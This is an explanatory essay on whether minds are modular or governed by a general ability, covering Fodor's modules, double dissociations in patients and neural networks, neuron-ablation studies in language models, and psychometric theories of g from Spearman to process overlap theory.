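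Gall assigned 27 faculties to organs in the brain and believed that a well-developed organ raised a bump on the skull. He was wrong about the bumps, but neuroscientists kept the idea that different brain areas do different mental work. But not every ability needs its own brain area or faculty. Descartes denied that there was a faculty of judgement because he thought the will and the intellect produced judgements together.

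In 1983, the philosopher Jerry Fodor revived the idea of vertical faculties, which he called modules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists the nine features he attributed to them.

| Feature | Explanation or example |
|---|---|
| Domain specificity | The module handles one kind of input, such as faces or sentences |
| Mandatory operation | People can't hear their own language as mere noise |
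| Limited central access | Listeners know what a sentence means but not how they worked it out |
| Speed | The process takes half a second or less |
| Informational encapsulation | The module can't use what the person knows elsewhere |
| Shallow outputs | Vision can identify a dog but not a proton |
| Fixed neural architecture | Particular brain circuits do the work |
| Characteristic breakdowns | Brain damage can remove face recognition and spare other abilities |
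| Characteristic development | Children typically say single words at 12 months and use complex grammar at 24 |

Fodor counted a system as a module if it had most of these features to an appreciable degree. Encapsulation mattered most to him. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, evidently because the visual system can't use the measurement.

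Fodor applied the idea only to perception and language. He thought that reasoning could not be modular, because anything a person knows might be relevant to what they should believe. A juror deciding whether a witness lied may need to know about train timetables, eyesight or the witness's marriage. A system that could consult only its own store of information would miss such connections. On Fodor's view, a person has many modules that supply information, but the part of the mind that solves problems and makes plans isn't a collection of modules.

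Even the modules he accepted may share brain circuits with other abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes evidence that an area once thought to be dedicated to faces also responds to cars and birds, and that Broca's area, long associated with speech, also helps people recognise actions. Two abilities can therefore use some of the same brain tissue and still be separate in other senses.

### Whether reasoning is modular too

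Some evolutionary psychologists thought Fodor had applied modularity to too little of the mind. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued in 1992 that human ancestors repeatedly faced the same problems, such as finding food, shelter and mates. A specialised mechanism would solve each problem faster and more reliably than a general one, so natural selection should have produced many of them. They compared the mind to a Swiss Army knife. The anthropologist Dan Sperber also extended the idea of modules to reasoning, and philosophers call the resulting view massive modularity.

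*Modularity in cognition* (2006), by Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban, defines modules by functional specialisation and drops Fodor's requirements of automatic operation and encapsulation. This weaker definition makes modularity easier to defend, but it also means that Fodor's argument about the juror and the claim that reasoning is modular can both be correct.

Fodor's main objection was that something has to send each problem to the right module. If a neighbour offers to lend a ladder in return for help with a fence, the offer should go to a module for social exchange, not to one for choosing food. Whatever decides where problems go has to handle offers, food and everything else, so at least one part of the mind would be general.

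Barrett replied that modules do not need a central dispatcher. Enzymes in a cell float among thousands of kinds of molecule, and each enzyme binds only to those that fit its shape. Perceptual systems could similarly put their results in a shared workspace, where each module responds only to what matches its template. This answers the objection in principle, but each template still has to pick out the right cases. Recognising that a remark about a ladder is an offer of exchange may take much of the intelligence the module was supposed to supply.

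There is little direct evidence that reasoning consists of separate modules. Researchers proposed a module for social exchange partly because some patients had trouble with it, but those patients also had other social difficulties. People who reason well on one subject also tend to reason well on others, which suggests a general mechanism, although modules with shared parts could produce the same correlation.

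A related problem is how modules would combine their results. Seating quarrelsome guests around a small table, for example, takes both social and spatial reasoning. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who regards the mind as massively but not wholly modular, has suggested that language combines the results. If he is right, people who lose language should have trouble with any thinking that requires more than one module.

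### What patients can show

In 1953 a surgeon removed part of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a young man with severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could hardly form new memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he didn't remember doing it before.

A case like this, in which one ability is impaired and another survives, is called a dissociation. It doesn't by itself show that the abilities depend on different parts of the brain, because one may be more demanding than the other. Suppose that both draw on a single resource, and that remembering events takes 70 units of it while learning to trace takes 40. Damage that leaves 50 units would then prevent someone from remembering events but not from learning to trace. On these assumptions, no amount of damage could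 prevent someone from learning to trace while leaving them able to remember events.

Neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation, in which one group of patients is impaired on one task but not another, and a second group has the reverse pattern. In 1996 Barbara Knowlton and colleagues used a game in which players saw some cards and guessed whether they meant rain or sunshine. The cards predicted the weather imperfectly, so players did better by picking up the pattern gradually than by memorising single rounds. Over the first 50 rounds, patients with amnesia improved about as much as healthy people but remembered little about the session. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which affects a different part of the brain, failed to improve over those rounds but remembered the session normally. A single mental resource cannot explain both results by being more depleted in some patients than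 in others. If the patients with amnesia had enough of it to learn but too little to remember, then the Parkinson's patients, who had enough to remember, should also have been able to learn.

Psychologists once treated double dissociation as close to proof of separate modules. In 1995 David Plaut challenged this inference in *Double dissociation without modularity*. Some patients with brain damage read concrete words better than abstract ones. Another patient, known as CAV, read 55% of abstract words correctly but did worse with concrete words. Plaut trained an artificial neural network to get from a word's spelling to its meaning and then damaged it.

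The network had no separate module for concrete or abstract words. James McClelland and Gary Lupyan explain in *Commentary on Thomas* that it had feed-forward connections leading from spelling towards meaning, and recurrent connections that looped back so that the network could correct a rough first attempt. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and relied less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore mainly impaired performance on abstract words, while damage to the recurrent connections mainly impaired performance on concrete words. But random damage to either set could sometimes produce either pattern.

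*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, by Patrick Juola and Kim Plunkett, argues that chance alone can produce a double dissociation in a network with a single mechanism. Suppose that damage affects two abilities equally on average, and that the difference between a patient's two scores follows a normal distribution. Of 1,000 patients, about 23 would be at least two standard deviations worse at one ability, and another 23 would be that much worse at the other. Researchers who published only these extreme cases would seem to have found a double dissociation.

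Chance can't easily explain Knowlton's result, because she compared groups of patients whose damage was in different places. Plaut's network is a better counterexample, but two of its parts do contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and someone who inferred this from the damage would be right. They would go wrong only by labelling one part "abstract" and the other "concrete". Chater concluded that researchers should judge each case individually, together with other evidence, because no general principle lets them infer the structure of a mind from a double dissociation.

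### Language and reasoning in the brain

Language and reasoning are a good test because researchers have evidence from both patients and brain scans. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind*, describe a set of areas, mostly at the front and side of the left half of the brain, that respond selectively to language. Researchers identify a person's language network by scanning them while they read sentences and lists of invented words, then finding the areas that respond more to the sentences. When the same person is given sums, computer code or music, the network responds only weakly.

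Studying people with aphasia, who have lost much of their language through brain damage, can show whether reasoning needs language, which a scan can't do. The New York Times (2024) reports that some of them can still do algebra and play chess. After seeing that 123 becomes 321, they can work out that 456 becomes 654.

Kean and colleagues (2026) studied logic using brain scans and tests of people with brain damage. Kean told PsyPost that the scans showed whether language areas take part in reasoning, and the patients whether it needs them. In healthy adults, neither inductive tasks, which involve working out a rule, nor deductive tasks, which involve judging whether a conclusion follows, engaged the language network. Two people with severe aphasia and extensive damage to the left half of the brain could still reason logically.

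Reasoning itself turned out to have separate parts. Induction engaged the multiple demand network, a set of areas active in many kinds of difficult task, but deduction engaged other areas. The McGovern Institute, where the researchers work, describes this as surprising because many scientists had expected that network to be important for logic in general.

Aphasia provides only half of a double dissociation. Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues provided the other half in 2018, when they reported that damage to the multiple demand network predicted worse problem-solving, while damage to the language network did not. Together with the scans, this is strong evidence that adults can lose language and problem-solving separately, and that the two abilities depend on largely different brain areas. It also counts against Carruthers's suggestion, though not decisively, because a logic puzzle may not require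 combining social and spatial knowledge.

The evidence shows less about how the abilities develop. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in adults don't show that language and thought developed separately. The patients had used language for decades before they lost it, and it may have helped them learn to reason, even if they could later reason without it.

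### Two kinds of competence with language

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald et al., 2023) applies the division between language and thought to AI. It defines formal competence as knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, and functional competence as the ability to understand and use language in the world. Functional competence includes logic, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is a formal mistake. "The keys are in the cabinet, so the cabinet is in the keys" is grammatical but illogical, which makes it a functional mistake.

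Mahowald and colleagues thought that language models had developed surprisingly good formal competence but were still unreliable at functional tasks. That description is out of date, as GPT-5's full marks for mathematics show. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved selectively. Training raised its mathematics score, but its developers found that its writing was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

Mahowald and colleagues also suggested that a model that used language as people do might need specialised mechanisms for formal competence, separate from its other mechanisms. Better scores can't confirm this, so researchers have looked inside the models.

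### Disabling parts of a language model

Researchers can switch off chosen parts of a model and test what it can still do, which they can't do with people. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) borrowed the method neuroscientists use to find the brain's language network. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, and selected the 1% of units whose activity was most elevated for the sentences compared with the strings. They then set those units to zero in ten models. One model that had previously finished the saying "The quick brown fox" now continued it with "foolfoolfoolfool". Switching off the same number of randomly chosen units did little harm.

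The same method worked poorly for reasoning. Only three of the ten models showed specialised units for difficult problems, and only four for understanding other people's beliefs. Without its language units, a model couldn't process a question in words, so it failed at everything. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledged that the brain's separation of language from thought was not evident in these models.

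In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) doubted that even the language units are specific to language. In most models, a few units have values up to 20 times larger than their neighbours. A search for large differences tends to select these units, and setting them to zero can wreck a model whatever their function. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested models with up to 90 billion parameters and found that switching off "mathematics" units often harmed reasoning about other people's beliefs more than switching off the units selected for such reasoning.

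Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits, the smallest sets of connections that preserve at least 85% of a model's performance on a task. They compared formal tasks, such as making verbs agree, with functional ones, such as naming capitals, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. If a model had a single language network, its circuits for formal tasks should share many connections. The median overlap between two formal circuits was 0.15, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.11 between a formal and a functional circuit.

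Separation was greater when a model had to do one task using only another task's circuit. On a scale where 1 is normal performance, formal circuits scored a median of 0.11 on other formal tasks, and functional circuits scored 0.14 on other functional tasks. When the circuit and the task were of different types, the medians were 0.01 and 0.05. All of these scores are low, so the circuits were of little use for any task but their own.

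The clearest evidence of separate parts comes from larger models. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. They wrote each problem in two versions with different answers, such as "The keys on the table" (are) and "The key on the table" (is). Each neuron then received a score:

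importance = (activity in the original − activity in the alternative) × effect of the neuron's activity on the answer

A neuron with an activity of 0.9 for "keys" and 0.1 for "key", and an effect of 0.5 on the verb, scores 0.4. A neuron with the same difference in activity but no effect on the verb scores zero.

For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons. The average overlap, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set, was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each task had 1,000 top neurons, two tasks would share about 230 within a domain and 58 across domains. The researchers then tested the effect of disabling one task's neurons on a different task. They gave those neurons the activity they would have had in an alternative version of the different task's problem, and accuracy on that task fell.

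| Neurons disabled | Fall on tasks in the same domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

When researchers disabled language neurons in models, the models made grammatical errors but mostly still reasoned correctly. When the researchers disabled neurons for physical reasoning, the models wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions. This is a double dissociation, and the researchers could see which neurons they had disabled.

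This result need not contradict AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose models could do nothing without their language units. Han's method gives a low score to neurons that help a model read both versions of a problem, because their activity is similar in each. The "language neurons" in the table settle points of grammar, and a model may need many others to understand the question at all. Even within a domain, two tasks had mostly different top neurons, so these modules are much looser than Fodor's.

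The match with the human brain is also imperfect. Han and colleagues grouped logic with arithmetic and code because they expected all three to use the multiple demand network, but Kean found that deduction in people relies on other areas. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner.

Results like these can depend on choices that seem minor. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), disabling the 0.5% of units most involved in grammar lowered scores by 5.34%, while disabling random units lowered them by 0.97%. When 5% of units were disabled, the drops were 15.17% and 12.72%, so the relative difference was much smaller. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for separate English and Chinese neurons in 17 models. Disabling the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every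 model, but only five models showed a clear double dissociation. Which language seemed separable depended partly on how the researchers measured a neuron's importance.

A system can fail in specific ways without having separate modules. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling different components of language models produced errors like those of different kinds of aphasia, even though the models' language processing was densely entangled and widely spread. Plaut found something similar in a far smaller network.

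It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the leading models of 2026. The six models that Han and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025. In GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019 that could not do the reasoning tasks, they found a division between language and everything else but none between kinds of reasoning. That suggests specialisation increases with ability, so newer models may have more of it. However, the six models also differ from GPT-2 in size and training, so ability may not be the cause. Many newer models are built with separate groups of neurons, called experts, which may divide the work differently. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 because it requires the models' weights, which OpenAI and Anthropic have not published.

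## One ability or many in humans

Psychologists can't disable chosen neurons in a living person, as researchers can in a language model, so they have relied mostly on how test scores vary between people. This evidence seems to favour a single ability. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reviews the human research and reports an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 across a wide range of tests. Psychologists use the term "positive manifold" for a pattern in which every test in a battery correlates positively with every other. They have found it in many cultures, and in dogs, deer and orangutans.

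A correlation of 0.5 between two tests allows many exceptions. If the tests have the same spread, people who score 10 points above the mean on one average about 5 points above the mean on the other, and some of them score below it. Researchers generally accept that the correlations exist but disagree about what causes them.

### How factor analysis works

Suppose that a psychologist gives many people tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and visual puzzles, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5.

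| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Puzzles | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

She rescales the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 3. Principal component analysis then looks for the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from person to person, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The three tests are interchangeable here, so each gets a weight of 1/√3. The variance of the sum is one-third of the total of all nine numbers in the table:

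(3 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) / 3 = 2

This first component therefore holds 2/3, or 67%, of the total variance. The other two components hold 0.5 each.

Principal component analysis produces a first component from any table of test scores, so finding one doesn't show that the tests measure a single ability. Even with three uncorrelated tests, the first component would account for 33% of the variance. The percentage also depends on the number of tests. With ten tests that all correlated at 0.5, it would be 55%.

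Factor analysis divides each score into a part that the tests share and a part specific to the test:

score = loading × g + specific part

A test's loading measures how strongly it depends on the general factor, *g*. If *g* is all that two tests share, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. In the example, each loading is about 0.71, because 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. This means *g* accounts for half the variance of each test. The share is similar in real test batteries, where Ilić and Gignac report that *g* usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in performance.

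### Spearman's schoolboys

The English psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the general factor in *General Intelligence* (1904). He compared boys' ranks in four school subjects with their musical ability and with how finely they could tell two tones apart. These are his correlations for the 22 boys who took music lessons.

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
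| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

The correlations are all positive. If a single factor explained them, Classics would also correlate more strongly than French with each of the other subjects, always by the same ratio. The actual ratios are 1.16 for English, 1.04 for mathematics, 1.02 for pitch and 1.11 for music. These are fairly consistent for a sample of 22 boys, and Spearman later developed this pattern into a formal test for a general factor.

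He also corrected his figures for measurement error, which makes correlations look weaker than they are, and he used a shooting target to check the correction. A man and a woman each fired more than once at the same series of numbered bands. The man's results correlated with the woman's at only 0.52, because both of them often missed. His own rounds correlated with each other at 0.74, and hers at 0.36. Dividing by the square root of their product recovers the truth, that they had aimed at identical targets:

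0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36) ≈ 1

When Spearman applied the method to children, he found that what the senses had in common correlated almost perfectly with what the measures of intelligence had in common. One estimate was 1.01, and since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the correction was not exact. He estimated that the general factor outweighed the specific one by 99 to 1 in Classics and 74 to 26 in mathematics. In music the two were about equal, and in telling weights apart the specific factor was four times as large as the general one.

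Spearman concluded that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)". With the words in brackets, he allowed that several things might lie behind the correlations. He left the nature of the function for later research. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g and Correlations* recounts that Spearman came to think of it as mental energy, while others have proposed mental speed.

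### Thomson's pool

*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) reports that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that the data did not require Spearman's explanation. Thomson imagined the mind as a large pool of small elements, which he called bonds. They might be inherited traits, facts, skills or habits of thought. The bonds are independent, so someone with one strong bond is no more likely than anyone else to have another strong one.

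Suppose that the pool contains 1,000 bonds and that each test draws at random on half of them. Any two tests will share about 250. If a score is the sum of the bonds that the test uses, the expected correlation between two tests is:

250 / √(500 × 500) = 0.5

Three such tests would produce the same table as before, with the first component again accounting for 67% of the variance, even though no single ability makes some people better than others at everything.

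Tests need not use equal shares of the pool. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, gives the general formula, in which p₁ and p₂ are the shares that two tests use:

expected correlation = √(p₁ × p₂)

In Thomson's model, a test that uses 81% of the bonds and one that uses 36% should correlate at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Spearman would get the same answer from loadings of 0.9 and 0.6. Thomson's model therefore also produces the constant ratios that Spearman took as a sign of a general factor. Raymond Cattell, a former pupil of Spearman's, remembered feeling close to panic when he saw this. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) confirms that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about the brain.

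Tredoux, who defends *g*, replies that Thomson assumed the general ability he claimed to do without, because a bond that can help with any test is already a small piece of general ability. He says the share of the pool that a test uses is the same thing as its *g*-loading, and that the model doesn't explain why some tests use more of the pool than others. He also argues that, on Thomson's model, ability should increase in proportion to the size of the pool, but brain size and intelligence correlate at only about 0.4 in adults.

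The point about brain size is weak, because Thomson never claimed that bonds were pieces of brain tissue. Tredoux is right that the bonds are not specialised, but one thing that varies from person to person is still different from a thousand things that vary independently. A drug that strengthened Spearman's *g* would raise every score, while one that strengthened a single bond in Thomson's model would raise half of the scores, by too little to notice.

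Defenders of *g* also cite the agreement between different batteries of tests. Krakauer notes that the general factors from independently constructed batteries correlate above 0.95, as if they all measured the same thing. Thomson's pool would produce similar agreement, because the agreement follows from the correlations between tests, whatever causes them. If two batteries had 20 tests each and every pair of the 40 tests correlated at 0.5, the total scores on the two batteries would correlate at 20/21, or about 0.95.

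Thomson wavered on whether a general factor exists. In his obituary of Spearman, he wrote that it probably does. In 1950 he suggested that the dispute would disappear if psychologists treated factors as statistics, like an average or a cost-of-living index, but he dropped the concessions from his next edition.

### Thurstone's primary abilities

Spearman's tables also contained some less obvious structure. In *Primary Mental Abilities* (1938), the American psychologist Louis Thurstone analysed 56 tests taken by 240 students and found that the tests formed clusters. He identified seven main abilities (verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, space, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning) and saw no need for a general factor.

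Thurstone could reach a different result from Spearman because the correlations between tests do not determine where the factors go. Factors are like the axes of a town map, which can run north and east or follow the streets without changing where the buildings are. Spearman's method put the first axis through the middle of all the tests. Thurstone rotated his axes until each test depended on as few factors as possible, which put an axis through each cluster of tests.

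The general factor came back when psychologists asked whether the clusters were independent. Suppose that two verbal tests each have a loading of 0.8 on a verbal factor, and two spatial tests have the same loading on a spatial factor. The verbal tests should correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The correlation between a verbal test and a spatial one should be:

0.8 × 0.8 × correlation between the two factors

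If the factors were independent, this would be zero. If it is 0.32, the factors correlate at 0.5, and a psychologist can run a second factor analysis on them and find *g* again.

Hans Eysenck reanalysed Louis Thurstone's data in 1939 and found a general factor that accounted for about 30% of the variance. Thurstone had tested mostly college students, a group already selected for ability. Spearman had pointed out in 1904 that such selection weakens correlations, and used this to explain low figures from Columbia University. When Louis and Thelma Thurstone tested schoolchildren, the primary abilities clearly correlated, and in 1941 the Thurstones accepted a general factor above those abilities.

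### Carroll's hierarchy and CHC theory

By the 1990s psychologists had published hundreds of factor analyses that used different tests and methods. The psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of data using a consistent method for *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993). He arranged the results in three layers, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, eight broad ones in the middle and general ability, or *g*, at the top. The narrow ability to repeat a list of digits, for example, falls under a broad memory ability.

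Cattell and his student John Horn had developed a similar map. It began with Cattell's distinction between fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised, or acquired, knowledge. The two correlate but change differently with age. Fluid reasoning typically declines from early adulthood, while vocabulary can keep growing into a person's sixties.

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines Cattell and Horn's model of intelligence with Carroll's. Ilić and Gignac count about 16 broad abilities in a recent version and identify seven as the most studied. Hendrycks and colleagues based the ten abilities in their test of GPT-5 on the same theory.

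| Broad ability | Typical test for people |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Completing a pattern of abstract shapes |
| Comprehension-knowledge | Defining words |
| Short-term memory | Repeating a series of digits |
| Visual processing | Recognising a shape after rotation |
| Quantitative knowledge | Arithmetic |
| Processing speed | Judging which of two lines is longer after a brief glimpse |
| Reading and writing | Answering questions about a passage |

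Carroll's work is the best evidence that people's abilities vary at more than one level. Ian Deary writes in The Psychologist that *g* is remarkable, but that psychometric intelligence also includes broad and specific abilities, which account for some of the variance. About half the variance between people in psychometric intelligence is stable from age 11 to about 80.

Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom criticised the combined theory in *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory* (2019). One objection is that Horn and Carroll disagreed about the top of the hierarchy. Carroll thought *g* was real and important, while Horn denied that the broad abilities had a common cause. A theory that combines their work without settling this disagreement leaves unclear whether intelligence is one ability or many.

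Their other objections concern the broad abilities. When independent researchers analysed commercial tests based on CHC, they often found fewer factors than the publishers had reported. *g* also accounted for most of the reliable variance, which left little for the broad abilities. This matters when a psychologist compares a child's memory with her reasoning. Suppose that *g* supplies 60% of the variance in each score, the broad ability 20% and measurement error 20%. Subtracting one score from the other removes *g*, so half of the variance in the difference is error. A psychologist who plans the child's teaching around her apparent strengths and weaknesses may be responding to measurement error rather than real differences in ability.

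This is a good reason to distrust small gaps in one person's profile, but a weaker reason to doubt that the broad abilities exist, since a real ability can be hard to measure separately. It would also be puzzling that reasoning and vocabulary change differently with age if *g* were all that mattered.

### Gardner's multiple intelligences

In *Frames of Mind* (1983), the psychologist Howard Gardner argued that testers had looked at too narrow a range of abilities. He proposed seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added naturalistic intelligence, which people use to recognise plants and animals.

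Gardner assessed candidates against eight criteria, though he did not require an intelligence to meet them all:

- Brain damage can remove the ability or spare it when others are lost.
- Some prodigies or savants have it to an exceptional degree.
- It has core operations, such as telling pitches apart in music.
- It develops along its own path to an expert level.
- It has a plausible evolutionary history.
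- Experiments can separate it from other abilities.
- Test scores support the separation.
- People can express it in symbols, such as words or musical notation.

Most of Gardner's evidence concerns something other than correlations. One of his favourite cases was the Russian composer Vissarion Shebalin, who kept composing after strokes had badly damaged his ability to speak and understand speech. Language and musical ability can still be positively correlated across healthy people, so a positive manifold doesn't refute most of Gardner's evidence.

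One of Howard Gardner's criteria for a separate intelligence concerns test scores. Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested his theory in *Beyond g* (2006) by giving 200 adults two tests for each of his eight intelligences. They found a large general factor, *g*. Scores on the linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests depended on it substantially, while scores on the others, especially the bodily-kinesthetic tests, depended on it less. After the researchers removed *g*, the two tests in most areas were still correlated, but only weakly.

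Gardner objected that the tests relied heavily on language and logic, whatever they were supposed to measure. This is a fair complaint about a written test of social understanding, but he still has no scores that support his list of intelligences. Spearman's figures also fit the list poorly, though they come from only 22 boys. Gardner counts telling pitches apart as a core musical operation, but it correlated at 0.66 with Classics and 0.40 with music. The case for separate intelligences is strongest for music and movement, which many people would call talents.

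### Abilities that help one another

Two more recent theories accept the general factor as a statistic but deny that it has a single cause. In 2006, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed one of them, mutualism, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. They suggested that abilities start out independent and that growth in one helps the others grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow explanations of arithmetic, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean.

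The model adapts equations that ecologists use for species that benefit one another. Growth stops when each ability reaches:

final level = own limit + Σ (help received × final level of the other ability)

An ability's own limit is the level it would reach without help from the other abilities, given the child's genes and surroundings. Suppose there are three abilities, vocabulary, arithmetic and drawing, and each gains 0.2 points for every point in the other two. A child whose limits are all 6 will reach 10 in each ability. A second child has the same limits for arithmetic and drawing but a limit of 24 for vocabulary. Her higher vocabulary limit raises all three scores, to 30 in vocabulary and 15 in each of the other two, because 6 + 0.2 × (30 + 15) = 15.

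If the limits are uncorrelated across children and vary equally, this amount of help makes every pair of final abilities correlate at exactly 0.5. The table of three tests therefore fits a third explanation.

On this view, *g* is an index. When bread becomes more expensive, the cost-of-living index rises, but the index has no effect on the price of bread. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* calls the reading in which *g* causes people's scores "reflective" and the one in which *g* results from them "formative". Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, concluded that if mutualism is right, searching for *g* in the genes or the brain is useless. Boring's old definition can then be taken more seriously, since intelligence is a summary of the scores.

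Mutualism predicts that strength in one ability leads to later growth in others. In a 2017 study, Rogier Kievit and colleagues found this pattern in 785 people aged 14 to 25, each tested twice. People who started with higher scores in either vocabulary or reasoning gained more in the other.

Mutualism also suggests that correlations between abilities should strengthen during childhood, as the abilities keep helping one another develop. The evidence for that is less clear. Spearman found that the link between sensory discrimination and intelligence was about as strong in older children as in younger ones, although he compared only ages 9 to 14. Defenders of *g* can also point to training studies, in which people who practise memory tasks usually improve at similar tasks but show little gain in reasoning. A mutualist can answer that a few weeks of practice is short compared with a childhood.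 The same studies also offer little evidence that practice can raise *g* itself.

### Tests that share processes

Process overlap theory is closer to Thomson's. Kovacs and Conway (2016) argued in *Process Overlap Theory* that any test item requires several processes. Some are specific, such as those for handling words or shapes, and others are general, especially the executive processes that control attention and hold information in mind. Burgoyne (2022) explains that this accounts for the hierarchy because all tests draw on the general processes, so they all correlate, and tests of the same kind also share specific processes, so they form clusters. Thomson's random draws from a single pool don't produce such clusters by themselves.

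The processes also can't fully replace one another. In a simplified version, a person solves a puzzle only if both kinds of process succeed:

chance of solving = chance that general processes succeed × chance that specific processes succeed

Someone with a 0.5 chance of meeting the attention demands of such a puzzle and a 0.9 chance of meeting its spatial demands solves 45% of them. Perfect spatial skill would raise that only to 50%, because attention would still fail half the time. Weak executive processes would lower scores on every kind of test, while people with strong ones would differ mostly in their specific skills. The theory therefore predicts that scores will correlate more strongly among people of low ability. Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel had reported such a pattern in 1989, with correlations about twice as high in the lowest-scoring group as in the highest.

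Kovacs and Conway also simulated test scores from the theory without a general ability. A model with a general factor at the top fitted the simulated data, so a good fit to real data can't show that such an ability exists. They concluded in a later paper (2019) that IQ should be read as an index of specific abilities.

Linda Gottfredson, a prominent defender of *g*, replied in *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016). Her argument has some merit. If nearly every test requires the same executive processes, people who are strong in them will do better at nearly everything, which is much of what defenders of *g* have always claimed. Spearman had expected correlations to weaken at high ability, so Detterman and Daniel's result doesn't count against him. The remaining disagreement is whether executive control is one process or several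 that are just used in the same tests.

### Differences between people and mechanisms within one

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistic, from psychological *g*, a capacity that causes the correlations between test scores. The evidence for the statistic is excellent. An employer who knows only that an applicant has a large vocabulary should expect him to reason better than average, whichever theory is right. The evidence for the broad abilities is good too, though testers often measure them poorly in individuals.

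A general factor in test scores does not establish that each person has a single general ability. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes how *g* theory treats a pattern of differences between people as something that operates inside each person. Thomson's pool shows that a general factor can appear without a single mechanism behind it. A single mechanism could also exist without producing a general factor. Suppose that everyone solved every problem with one reasoning mechanism, and that it worked equally well in every person. People would differ only in specific knowledge and skills, so their scores might not correlate at all, in which case a factor analysis would find no general factor.

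To find out how many mental mechanisms one person has, psychologists need evidence beyond correlations between test scores, such as brain damage, brain scans and the effects of training. For example, verbal and reasoning scores correlate across healthy people, yet some patients with severe aphasia can still reason logically.

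## One ability or many in AI systems

Researchers can also run a factor analysis on AI systems, with language models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. Most who have tried this found a stronger general factor than the human one. They disagree about what causes it, as researchers do about the human factor.

### How strong the general factor is

Ryan Burnell and colleagues made an early attempt to find out whether language models have one ability or several in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). The team included Andrew Conway, who had worked on process overlap theory, and José Hernández-Orallo, who devised the C-test. They analysed the scores of 29 language models on HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford University, and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Kearns points out that their statistical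 model fitted the data poorly, and that one factor dominated, with scores on it rising with model size. With only 29 models, it is hard to tell three real factors from one factor and some noise.

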